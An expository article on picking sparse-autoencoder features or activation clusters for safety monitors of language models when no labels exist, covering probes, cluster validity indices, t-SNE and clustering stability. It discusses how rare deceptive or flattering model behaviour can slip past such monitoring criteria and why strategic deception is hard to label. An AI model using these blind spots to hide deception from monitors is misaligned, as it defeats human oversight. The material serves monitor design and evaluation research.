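# Choosing interpretability features to monitor when there is no ground truth

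## What it means to choose a feature without labels

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much recent work concerns large language models, and one hoped-for application is a monitor that checks a model's internal state during use and raises an alarm at signs of, for example, deception. Someone has to choose which parts of that state to monitor. Current methods produce tens of thousands of candidates, usually with no labels to show which ones correspond to anything real.

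Features are extracted from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers, so it is a point, or vector, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can also represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Neither hypothesis is settled. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the strong claim that every concept is a direction fails for some models, and that the field still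 lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

Here, a feature is a candidate unit of the network's internal activity, usually a direction in activation space. A concept is the property in the text or the world that a feature should track, such as "this statement is false". Papers often use "feature" for both, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions "latents". *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) also defines the two separately and specifies concepts with descriptions in ordinary language.

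### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations. To build a linear probe for false statements, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, records the activations they produce, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, because a probe needs labels, it can only find a concept that somebody was already looking for and had defined precisely enough to label. They also warn that a successful probe shows only a correlation, since the network may not use the information that the probe finds in its activations.

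A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small two-layer network, which researchers train on the activations of the large one. From an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns negative values into zeros. The result, $z$, is a sparse code: $m$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum. Every feature $j$ has its own decoder vector $d_j$, a fixed direction in activation space, and contributes $z_j$ times that vector. Training minimises the loss

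$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

in which the squared term grows with the reconstruction error, the other term grows with the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Some variants impose sparsity directly instead. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero.

For example, an SAE for activations with two entries might have three decoder vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. This doesn't show whether the large network itself uses one quantity here or two.

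Because of superposition, researchers make $m$ much larger than the number of dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a standard ratio of 32 features per dimension, which gives 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for one layer of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained for the Gemma 3 models have between about 16,000 and a million features each, and cover three sites in every layer. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one of these releases, generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had 33.6 million features for a single layer of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 65% of those features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Fewer than 300 were active on an average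 token.

In a dictionary this large, some features will match a concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out about SAE benchmarks. A test for a concept that wrongly passes one irrelevant feature in a thousand will pass about 74 of Gemma's 73,728. Retraining adds more candidates. Two SAEs can have only a minority of their features in common even when they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a training run's random initial weights and other random choices.

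### Explained variance and cosine similarity

Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the activations:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Suppose there are four activations, each a single number: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. An SAE that returns 3, 4, 6 and 7 makes squared errors of 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so its explained variance is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. One that returned 5 every time would score 0.

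Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) treats features from two SAEs as a match when their decoder vectors have a cosine of at least 0.7. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically around 0.02 in size, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be luck, even though it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

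High explained variance does not guarantee that an SAE's decoder vectors match the directions that generated the data. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. One design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder vector with a cosine above 0.8. Another, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a harder version, where some directions were active far more often than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, while the other three designs found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

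### Why the right answer is missing

The researchers could calculate those percentages only because they had made the directions themselves. Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason the field uses proxy scores instead. Templeton and colleagues, who had no gold standard for the quality of an SAE, used the training loss as a proxy. This proxy is known to fail in an extreme case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction but would have no structure worth studying.

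Anyone can label a text as French or as Python code, but labels are scarce for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be doing so by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model that plays a deceptive character on request may simply be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so that it gives a false answer honestly. Labelling such cases requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, which a detector was supposed to help identify.

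### Scores that need no labels

A label-free criterion is a score for features, models or clusterings that a researcher can compute without ground truth. One family of these criteria comes from cluster analysis, where an algorithm sorts data points into groups. A cluster validity index scores the grouping from the data alone, usually by how compact the groups are and how far apart they are.

Stability is agreement between the final results of repeated runs. A researcher retrains an SAE with new seeds, or repeats a clustering on fresh samples, and keeps the features or clusters that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues score each feature by the share of other runs that contain a match for it. Agreement criteria compare different models or methods on the same inputs. If two separately trained classifiers give the same answers, or two interpretability methods find the same direction, researchers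 trust the shared result more because they expect independent mistakes to coincide rarely.

Logical consistency can be used to test features that should represent truth or belief. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so the probabilities a probe assigns to them should add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in activation space that meets conditions like this, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that someone still has to construct clear positive and negative cases for it.

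An explanation score measures how well a written description of a feature predicts which passages activate it. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, one language model writes a short description from up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active. Another model gets only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is its accuracy, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

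### The question, stated exactly

A criterion can stand in for the ground truth only if it ranks the available candidates in the same order as the ground truth would. Chanin holds SAE benchmarks to the same standard. Where an SAE's true quality is known, the benchmark score should rise with it.

The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. A criterion can score fairly well on ρ and still rank the wrong feature first. Suppose five features have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the criterion ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Then ρ is 0.7, but a monitor with room for only one feature gets the second-best.

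A score needs to distinguish among the candidates one actually has. It can separate a working SAE from a broken one and still not help in choosing among ten decent ones. Chanin compared benchmark scores on four SAEs with large deliberate differences, and the scores broadly agreed on the order, with an average ρ of 0.44. On four close variants of one design, the average was 0.08. A synthetic test in the same study shows how a score can fail to separate SAEs of different quality when it is near its maximum for most of them. Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a handful of SAE features, gave accuracies above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between their decoder vectors and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

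### What a "right" feature is

Calling a feature valid can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from testing for one and claiming another. It can mean that the feature recurs because of the data, so that any well-executed training run would find it. It can mean that the model uses the feature, so that changing the feature changes the output. Or it can mean that the feature tracks the concept one wants to monitor.

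A feature can easily recur across training runs without tracking the concept it is meant to detect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers data in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method can then recover a real and repeatable quantity that reflects neither of them separately. Such a feature could reappear with every seed and still be a poor detector of sentiment. Recurrence also counts only if it comes from the data, since runs that share a starting point may agree for that reason alone.

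A feature can track a concept without the model using it to produce an answer. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, gives an example. When a Claude model was asked for the colour of grass, two active features both looked like "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern green as a hexadecimal colour code, and when the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Whether a model uses a feature therefore depends on the task. *Circuits Updates* also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten groups of lookalike features and guessed which member of each group would alter the model's behaviour. On a scale where 0 is perfect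 and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the activating texts alone, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into. In this small sample, the activating texts alone were of little help in predicting what a feature does.

Joshi and colleagues explain the distinction using the statistician's ladder from association to intervention. If activations predict that a model will refuse a request, that supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from them. Showing that the activations influence refusal requires changing them and observing the effect. On their account, an explanation score is on the lowest rung, association, because it measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature causes. That may be enough for a monitor, since an alarm needs a reliable sign of the concept more than it needs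 a cause.

### Four ways to test a criterion

The most direct way to check a criterion that works without labels is to test it on synthetic data with a known answer. Chanin did this for benchmarks that use some concept labels but also stand in for the missing list of true features. The test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, 35 SAEs trained on them, and a "perfect oracle", an artificial SAE given the true directions. In its best setting, sparse probing correlated with the SAEs' true quality at ρ = 0.87. Another benchmark, spurious correlation removal, measures how much a classifier's bias shrinks when the features behind it are deleted. At its standard setting, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With many more features deleted, its ρ fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Such tests are limited because real activations may differ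 from the artificial ones in ways that matter.

A planted distractor brings the test closer to real models. The researcher adds a conspicuous, irrelevant detail to the data, such as a stray word at the end of half the texts, and checks whether the criterion ranks a feature for the stray word above the feature for the concept. A random control repeats the procedure where nothing meaningful could have been learned, for instance on an SAE whose decoder vectors stay frozen at their random starting values. If the score is nearly as high as in the original run, a high score is not evidence of learning.

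Finally, a researcher can take a concept that has labels, choose features by the criterion alone, and then use the labels to check how good the choice was. Of the four tests, only this one measures, on a real model, whether the chosen feature tracks the concept. It works only for concepts that people can already label, so applying its result to hidden deception requires assuming that the criterion behaves the same way there.

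## Cluster validity indices tested on data with known clusters

Statisticians have tested cluster validity indices on data with known clusters since the 1980s, so these indices have a much longer record than any score designed for SAEs. Interpretability researchers could use them when clustering activations, where each point is a token or a text and a cluster could be a kind of behaviour. They could also use them when clustering decoder vectors, where each point is a feature and a cluster could be a family of related concepts. In both cases the clustering algorithm returns a partition, which assigns every point to a cluster. A different algorithm or number of clusters gives a different partition, and the researcher uses the index to choose which partition to keep.

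### What each index treats as a cluster

The silhouette compares two distances for each point. The first, $a$, is the mean distance to the other points in its own cluster. The second, $b$, is the mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A point's silhouette is close to 1 when the point is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 when it is on the border between two clusters, and negative when another cluster is nearer on average. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The silhouette of a partition is the average over all its points. By this definition, a cluster is a set of points that are closer on average to one another than to any other set.

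The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between two points in different clusters by the largest distance between two points in the same cluster. It assumes that each cluster has a clear gap around it. Since the index depends on only two distances, one stray point can change it greatly.

The Davies–Bouldin index favours clusters that are small compared with the distance to the next cluster. For each pair of clusters, it adds their spreads (the mean distance of the points from their own centre) and divides by the distance between the two centres. It then averages the highest value for each cluster, so lower scores are better. Two clusters with spreads of 1 and centres 4 apart score (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

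The variance ratio, also called the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the squared distances of cluster centres from the overall centre with the squared distances of points from their own cluster centres, correcting for the number of clusters. It assumes that clusters are tight balls, as does k-means, a common clustering algorithm that minimises the same squared distances within clusters.

All four indices suit roughly round clusters, which *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) calls globular. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives two nested rings as a classic case where the silhouette fails. A point on the outer ring is farther, on average, from the rest of its own ring than from the inner ring, so it gets a negative score even when the partition is correct.

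### How merging two real groups can raise the silhouette

The silhouette can also favour the wrong partition when every cluster is round. Suppose that 100 texts form one large group of 80 and two small groups of 10 each, which might be two kinds of deception. The mean distance within each small group is 1. The small groups are 1.5 apart, and both are 10 from the large group.

If the partition keeps the small groups apart, a point in either of them has $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, so it scores 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If the partition merges them, the point shares a cluster with nine points at a mean distance of 1 and ten at 1.5. Its $a$ rises slightly, to 1.26, but its $b$ rises to 10 because the nearest other cluster is now the large one, and its score becomes about 0.87. Points in the large group are 10 from the small groups either way, so their scores stay the same. If those scores are all 0.8,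 merging the small groups raises the overall silhouette from 0.71 to 0.81, and a researcher who keeps the higher-scoring partition treats two distinct groups as one.

Teng and colleagues found that choosing the number of clusters by silhouette can fail when one cluster is much larger than the others. They simulated networks of 240 or 600 nodes with three or eight known communities, where nodes in the same community were more likely to be linked. They then clustered each network into 2 to 20 groups and kept the number with the highest silhouette. In one setting, with 600 nodes and three communities, the probability of a link was 0.6 within a community and 0.1 between communities. The method found the right number in 100% of 200 runs when these communities were equal in size, and in 0% when one of them held 80% of the nodes. With eight communities, one of which held 65% of the nodes, it succeeded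 in at most 1% of runs in every setting they reported.

Finding the correct number of clusters did not guarantee a good partition either. In another network with one dominant community, the silhouette was highest at the true number, three, in 71% of runs, but the median adjusted Rand index was only 0.29. This index measures how well two partitions agree about which pairs of points belong together. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for random ones.

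Teng and colleagues also simulated networks with weighted links. The silhouette nearly always identified the right number of communities, even when one was dominant, if links between communities were few and much weaker than links within them. Separation also matters in the example of the 100 texts. If the two small groups are 8 apart instead of 1.5, their points score 0.88 when kept separate and 0.53 when merged, so the silhouette favors the correct partition. The silhouette is most likely to wrongly favor merging small groups when they resemble each other much more than they resemble everything else.

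Even a comparison with the true labels can fail to show the loss of small groups. Merging the two small groups of 10 leaves an adjusted Rand index of about 0.95, because most pairs of texts involve the large group. Teng and colleagues also found that agreement with the truth often stayed high in their networks after the smaller communities had merged.

### A benchmark of 26 indices

Simpson and colleagues tested 26 indices on 16,177 synthetic datasets, each with 2 to 50 known clusters in 2 to 200 dimensions. They ran eight clustering algorithms on every dataset, and each algorithm produced a series of partitions with different numbers of clusters. For each index, they ranked the partitions in a series twice, once by the index and once by closeness to the true clusters. Closeness combined six measures of agreement with the true labels, including the adjusted Rand index. They then calculated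 Spearman's correlation between the two rankings and checked whether the same partition came first in both.

They left out about 11.5% of the series, for which no partition had an adjusted Rand index of at least 0.6, because they thought it unreasonable to expect a validity index to rank partitions that were all poor. The results therefore describe how well an index works when at least one candidate partition is good. Someone clustering activations could not assume this, and could not make the same exclusion without labels.

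The silhouette had the highest mean correlation, 0.69, followed by the variance ratio at 0.66, Davies–Bouldin at 0.32 and Dunn at 0.10. CVNN, an index based on nearest neighbours, averaged −0.09, slightly worse than a random ranking would. The partition with the highest silhouette was the closest to the true clusters in 57.2% of cases, compared with 79.6% on an older collection of 972 datasets with compact, well-separated clusters.

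In a second test, all the candidate partitions of a dataset had the same number of clusters. When that number was correct, the partition with the highest silhouette was the best one in 55.5% of cases. This share fell to 34% when the partitions had 30% too few clusters, and to 38.7% when they had 30% too many. The table gives the mean rank correlations from both tests for the four indices described above.

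| Index | Number varies: all data | Overlapping clusters | Over 25 dimensions | Number fixed: all data | Overlapping clusters | Over 25 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Variance ratio | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Dunn | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.25 | −0.19 |

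The overlap was mild. In every dataset, at least 90% of points had a nearest neighbour from their own cluster. Even so, the silhouette's correlation dropped to 0.19 when the number of clusters was fixed.

The fixed-number results need some caution because the measures of agreement with the true labels were themselves unreliable there. This emerged from a test on partitions whose order of quality was known in advance, because they were made by merging or splitting true clusters in a controlled way. When the number of clusters was fixed, the six label-based measures hardly followed the known order. The silhouette's mean correlation with that order was 0.55 for the merged clusters and 0.21 for the split ones, so the unreliable label-based measures can't fully explain its poor results.

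The benchmark also shows that an index can appear valid because of the mix of candidate partitions it is tested on. The Ratkowsky–Lance index often falls as the number of clusters grows, whatever the quality of the partition. Among partitions with too many clusters, its mean correlation with the truth was 0.89, because fewer clusters were better there. Among partitions with too few, the correlation was −0.26. An earlier benchmark had reported high correlations for this index on datasets with two, four or six clusters, where nearly all the candidates had too many. Any label-free criterion could benefit in the same way when most candidates err in one direction.

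The clustering algorithm affected the results more than the properties of the data did. For example, the silhouette's mean correlation was 0.88 for partitions from HDBSCAN*, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, but 0.56 for partitions from Gaussian mixture models. In all but 13 of the 16,177 datasets, at least one index identified the best partition from at least one algorithm. But researchers can't tell which index to use, because the best choice depends partly on overlap, noise and compactness, none of which can be observed directly without labels. Simpson and colleagues recommend using several of the better indices together.

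### Other data, other winners

The ranking of the indices can change with the kind of data. Degen, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Patterns for Validating Clustering of Multivariate Time Series*, clustered correlation matrices. Their data were simulated sets of three time series whose correlations switched between 23 known patterns. They divided each set into segments and computed a correlation matrix for each segment. They then added errors to the correct clustering in 66 ways, by shifting segment boundaries, putting segments in the wrong clusters, or both.

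The silhouette followed the amount of damage closely, and its correlation with agreement with the truth was 0.91. Davies–Bouldin did about as well, at −0.90 (negative because lower values are better). The variance ratio ranked near the top in the benchmark by Simpson and colleagues, but here its correlation never reached 0.5. Its values for perfect clusterings ranged from 13 to 25,306, so a single value was a poor guide to how good a clustering was.

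The results also depended on the distance measure. When Degen and colleagues replaced their ordinary distances with the Förstner metric, which was designed for matrices of this kind, the correlation for Davies–Bouldin went from −0.90 to 0.02. Anyone who applies an index to activations has to make a similar choice, for instance between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The high correlations in this study also come from a fairly easy task. The patterns were far apart by design, and the candidate partitions were corrupted copies of the correct one. A real algorithm can produce compact, well-separated clusters that don't match the true ones.

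*A new approach for evaluating internal cluster validation indices* (Botta-Dukát, 2023) includes an example with 178 Italian wines made from three grape varieties, which a hierarchical algorithm clustered by 13 chemical measurements. The three-cluster partition had the right number of clusters, but its adjusted Rand index against the varieties was −0.01, no better than chance. The eight-cluster partition agreed best with the varieties, at 0.79. The silhouette and the variance ratio were both highest for this partition, but Davies–Bouldin was best for a two-cluster partition that agreed with the varieties no better than chance.

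The wine data also show that how well an index appears to perform depends on the measure of success. Over partitions into 2 to 15 clusters, the correlation with the adjusted Rand index was 0.90 for the variance ratio and 0.50 for the silhouette, although both selected the same partition. Extending the range to 100 clusters lowered the silhouette's correlation to −0.67 but did not change its first choice. Botta-Dukát therefore proposes dividing the quality of the selected partition by that of the best one available. On this measure, the silhouette scores the maximum of 1 for the wine data and Davies–Bouldin scores about 0. This measure makes sense for someone who will use only the top candidate, though one dataset is not enough to establish how often the top candidate will be good.

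### Thousands of dimensions

In the benchmark, "high-dimensional" means more than 25 dimensions, and no dataset had more than 200. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304. Extrapolating that far is risky because the difference between near and far distances usually shrinks, relative to the distances themselves, as dimensions are added. This makes it harder to tell distances within clusters from distances between them.

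Simpson and colleagues found that the silhouette and several other indices at first agreed better with the truth as the number of dimensions grew, then became much more erratic. The silhouette's correlation with the truth kept rising with dimension in datasets where it identified the best partition, but fell sharply in the others. They conjecture that extra dimensions made the problem easier until the loss of distance contrast outweighed the benefit. Every dimension they added carried information about the clusters, which they acknowledge may not be true of real data.

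A concept represented by a single direction would be a much harder case. Suppose two groups of activations have centres a distance $D$ apart, and the points vary randomly around their centres with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The mean squared distance is $2d\sigma^2$ between two points in the same group and $2d\sigma^2 + D^2$ between points in different groups. The silhouette is then approximately

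$$s \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2d\sigma^2}{2d\sigma^2 + D^2}}$$

If $D$ is $10\sigma$, a linear probe along the right direction would almost never misclassify a point, since the midpoint is five standard deviations from either centre. But the silhouette falls from about 0.8 in 2 dimensions to 0.11 in 200 and 0.01 in 2,304. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the effective number of dimensions smaller. Still, a researcher could dismiss a partition with a silhouette of 0.01 as meaningless even though it matches a concept that a probe can detect almost perfectly.

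### Clusters in t-SNE pictures

Many researchers judge clusters by eye from a two-dimensional picture of the data. They often draw it with t-SNE, which tries to place points that are neighbours in the original space close together on the page. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, mention language model interpretability as one of the fields that use it. Earlier work had proved that sufficiently well-separated round clusters in the data produce separate clusters in the picture. Bergam and colleagues proved that clear clusters in the picture do not show that the clusters in the data are well separated.

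The reason lies in how t-SNE measures closeness. For each point $i$, it converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point $i$. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. These factors cancel, so the probabilities stay the same and t-SNE can produce exactly the same pictures.

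Adding a constant to every squared distance between points changes the silhouette but leaves the t-SNE picture identical. For example, if two groups have a squared distance of 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups, the distances are 1 and 3, and the silhouette is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette falls to 0.004. Bergam and colleagues proved that a picture with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data whose own silhouette is arbitrarily close to 0. They also built an "impostor" of a dataset of genetic measurements from 2,638 cells. The impostor had very weak clusters, but its t-SNE picture looked almost the same as the original's.

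Adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order, so the picture may still show correctly which points are neighbours. But it can't be trusted to show how far apart the groups are. Neither can a silhouette calculated from the picture's coordinates, because it measures separation in the picture.

When the distances in a dataset are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions, tiny changes to the data can also produce completely different t-SNE pictures. In one demonstration, adding a single point at the centre of the data made two clear clusters disappear from the picture. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in its experiments t-SNE often drew distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. Someone looking for unusual behaviour in a t-SNE picture of activations could therefore miss the cases that stand out most in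 the original space.

### Rare, graded and overlapping behaviour

These studies tested the indices on synthetic point clouds, networks, wine data and correlation matrices, not on a language model's activations or decoder vectors, so their results apply to interpretability only to the extent that the data have similar structure. An index such as the silhouette might help separate texts by language if each language formed a large, compact group. But the behaviour a safety monitor is meant to detect may be rare or a matter of degree, and these indices are poorly suited to both cases.

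The silhouette averages over points, so a rare behaviour hardly affects it. If 10 texts out of 10,000 are deceptive, changing their scores from 0.9 to −0.9 lowers the average by only 0.0018. Averaging over clusters would give the rare ones more weight, but it would not prevent the merger in the earlier example, where that average is 0.49 with the two small groups apart and 0.84 with them merged. The benchmark by Simpson and colleagues provides little evidence about very rare groups, because none of its clusters was smaller than a tenth of the average size in its dataset. Even a correct clustering can score lower when its clusters are small. When Degen and colleagues cut the number of segments from 100 to 25, leaving fewer than two per cluster on average, the silhouette of the correct clustering fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

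Another problem is that graded behaviour may have no clusters to find. If a model's tendency to flatter the user varies evenly from none to extreme, cutting that range in half gives a silhouette of about 0.63, nearly twice the score for keeping the two genuine small groups apart. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't show that the data should be left whole. The midpoint is also unrelated to the level at which flattery becomes harmful, where a monitor would need its threshold.

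A partition also puts each point in exactly one cluster, but a text can be deceptive, in French and about medicine at once. Grouping the texts by language, subject or honesty would give three different partitions, each correct for its own concept. The silhouette would be highest for the grouping with the most compact and widely separated clusters, even if that grouping was by language. Similarly, k-means can split texts by a planted stray word instead of by whether they are true.

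## Stable clusterings with the wrong number of clusters

To measure clustering stability, a researcher clusters several slightly different versions of the data and checks whether the results agree. Unlike a cluster validity index, which scores the shape of a single partition, this method makes no assumption about shape. It is mainly used to choose K, the number of clusters, by trying several values and keeping the one whose results vary least.

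### Measuring instability

There are many versions of the method, and von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the procedure they share. For each value of K from 2 up to some maximum, the researcher

1. makes several perturbed copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise,
2. divides every copy into K clusters with the same algorithm,
3. measures the distance between each pair of the resulting clusterings, and
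4. averages these distances.

The chosen K is the one with the lowest average. A large perturbation can destroy the clusters, while a tiny one produces the same clustering every time, whatever K is.

Step 3 needs a distance that ignores the names of the clusters, since one run's "cluster 1" may be another run's "cluster 2". The minimal matching distance between clusterings $C$ and $C'$ of the same $n$ points is

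$$d_{MM}(C, C') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[C(X_i) \neq \pi(C'(X_i))\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of renaming the clusters. It is the share of points on which the clusterings disagree under the most favourable renaming. Suppose one run labels six points 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another labels them 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The labels differ on five points, but swapping the names in the second run leaves one disagreement, so the distance is 1/6.

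Two subsamples do not contain the same points. With k-means this is easy to handle, because each clustering has centres, and any new point can join the cluster with the nearest centre. The instability of an algorithm is then the expected distance between its clusterings of two independent samples of size $n$:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K, n) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(C_K(S_n),\, C_K(S'_n)\right)\right]$$

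The average in step 4 is an estimate of this quantity.

### Why people trust it

Von Luxburg illustrates the appeal with four equal clusters at the corners of a square. With K = 2, an algorithm can split the square into top and bottom or into left and right, depending on small differences between samples. The two solutions disagree on half the points, so if each occurs half the time, the instability is 0.25. With K = 5, the algorithm has to cut one of the four clusters in two, and which one it cuts also depends on the sample. Two runs that halve different clusters disagree on a quarter of the points. This happens in three out of four pairs of runs, so the instability is about 0.19. With K = 4, every run finds the same four clusters and the instability is close to 0.

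In this example, the least unstable K is the true one, and we can find it without defining a good cluster. The procedure also works with any clustering algorithm. But the argument depends on the picture being perfectly symmetric.

### Three groups that k-means always divides into two

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) gives a counterexample with three clusters, two of which are close together. For example, suppose three groups of equal size lie on a line, centred at 0, 4 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal version of k-means always finds the partition with the lowest mean squared distance between the points and their cluster centres.

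With K = 2, the algorithm has to merge two groups. If it merges those at 0 and 4, their shared centre is at 2 and the mean squared distance is 1 + (2/3) × 4, or about 3.7. If it merges those at 4 and 20, the shared centre is at 12 and the mean squared distance is about 43.7. Random variation between samples will almost never reverse such a large difference, so almost every run merges the groups at 0 and 4. K = 2 is therefore almost perfectly stable, even though there are three groups.

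A stable clustering can also have too many clusters. If the data consist of a large cluster and a small one, k-means with K = 3 minimizes its objective by splitting the large one, so it does this in every run. Ben-David and colleagues also considered points spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have no clusters. For any K, the best partition consists of K equal intervals, so with enough data every K is stable.

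### The theorem

These examples follow from a general result. Let $R(C)$ be the quantity that the algorithm minimises, such as the mean squared distance in k-means, calculated for the whole population that the samples come from. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if one clustering $C^*$ is the unique minimum of $R$, the instability goes to zero as the sample grows. The theorem has two conditions:

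- Any clustering whose $R$ is close enough to the minimum must itself be close to $C^*$.
- With enough data, the algorithm must find a clustering whose $R$ is close to the minimum, with high probability.

The proof takes three steps. Write $A(S)$ for the clustering that the algorithm produces from sample $S$. By the triangle inequality, two clusterings can be no farther apart than the sum of their distances from $C^*$:

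$$d(A(S_1), A(S_2)) \leq d(A(S_1), C^*) + d(C^*, A(S_2))$$

For large samples, the two conditions together ensure that $A(S)$ is within a small distance $\eta$ of $C^*$, except with a small probability $\delta$. The distance is never more than 1, so the expected distance between two clusterings is at most $2(\eta + \delta)$. Both $\eta$ and $\delta$ can be made as small as we like by taking a large enough sample. The argument holds whether or not K is correct.

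Instability persists in large samples when the data are symmetric. If three equal clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, K = 2 has three equally good solutions, one for each pair that could be merged. Two runs merge different pairs two-thirds of the time and then disagree on a third of the points, so the instability stays near 2/9 however much data there is. If one cluster is moved away from the other two, the instability disappears in large samples, although K = 2 is still the wrong number of clusters.

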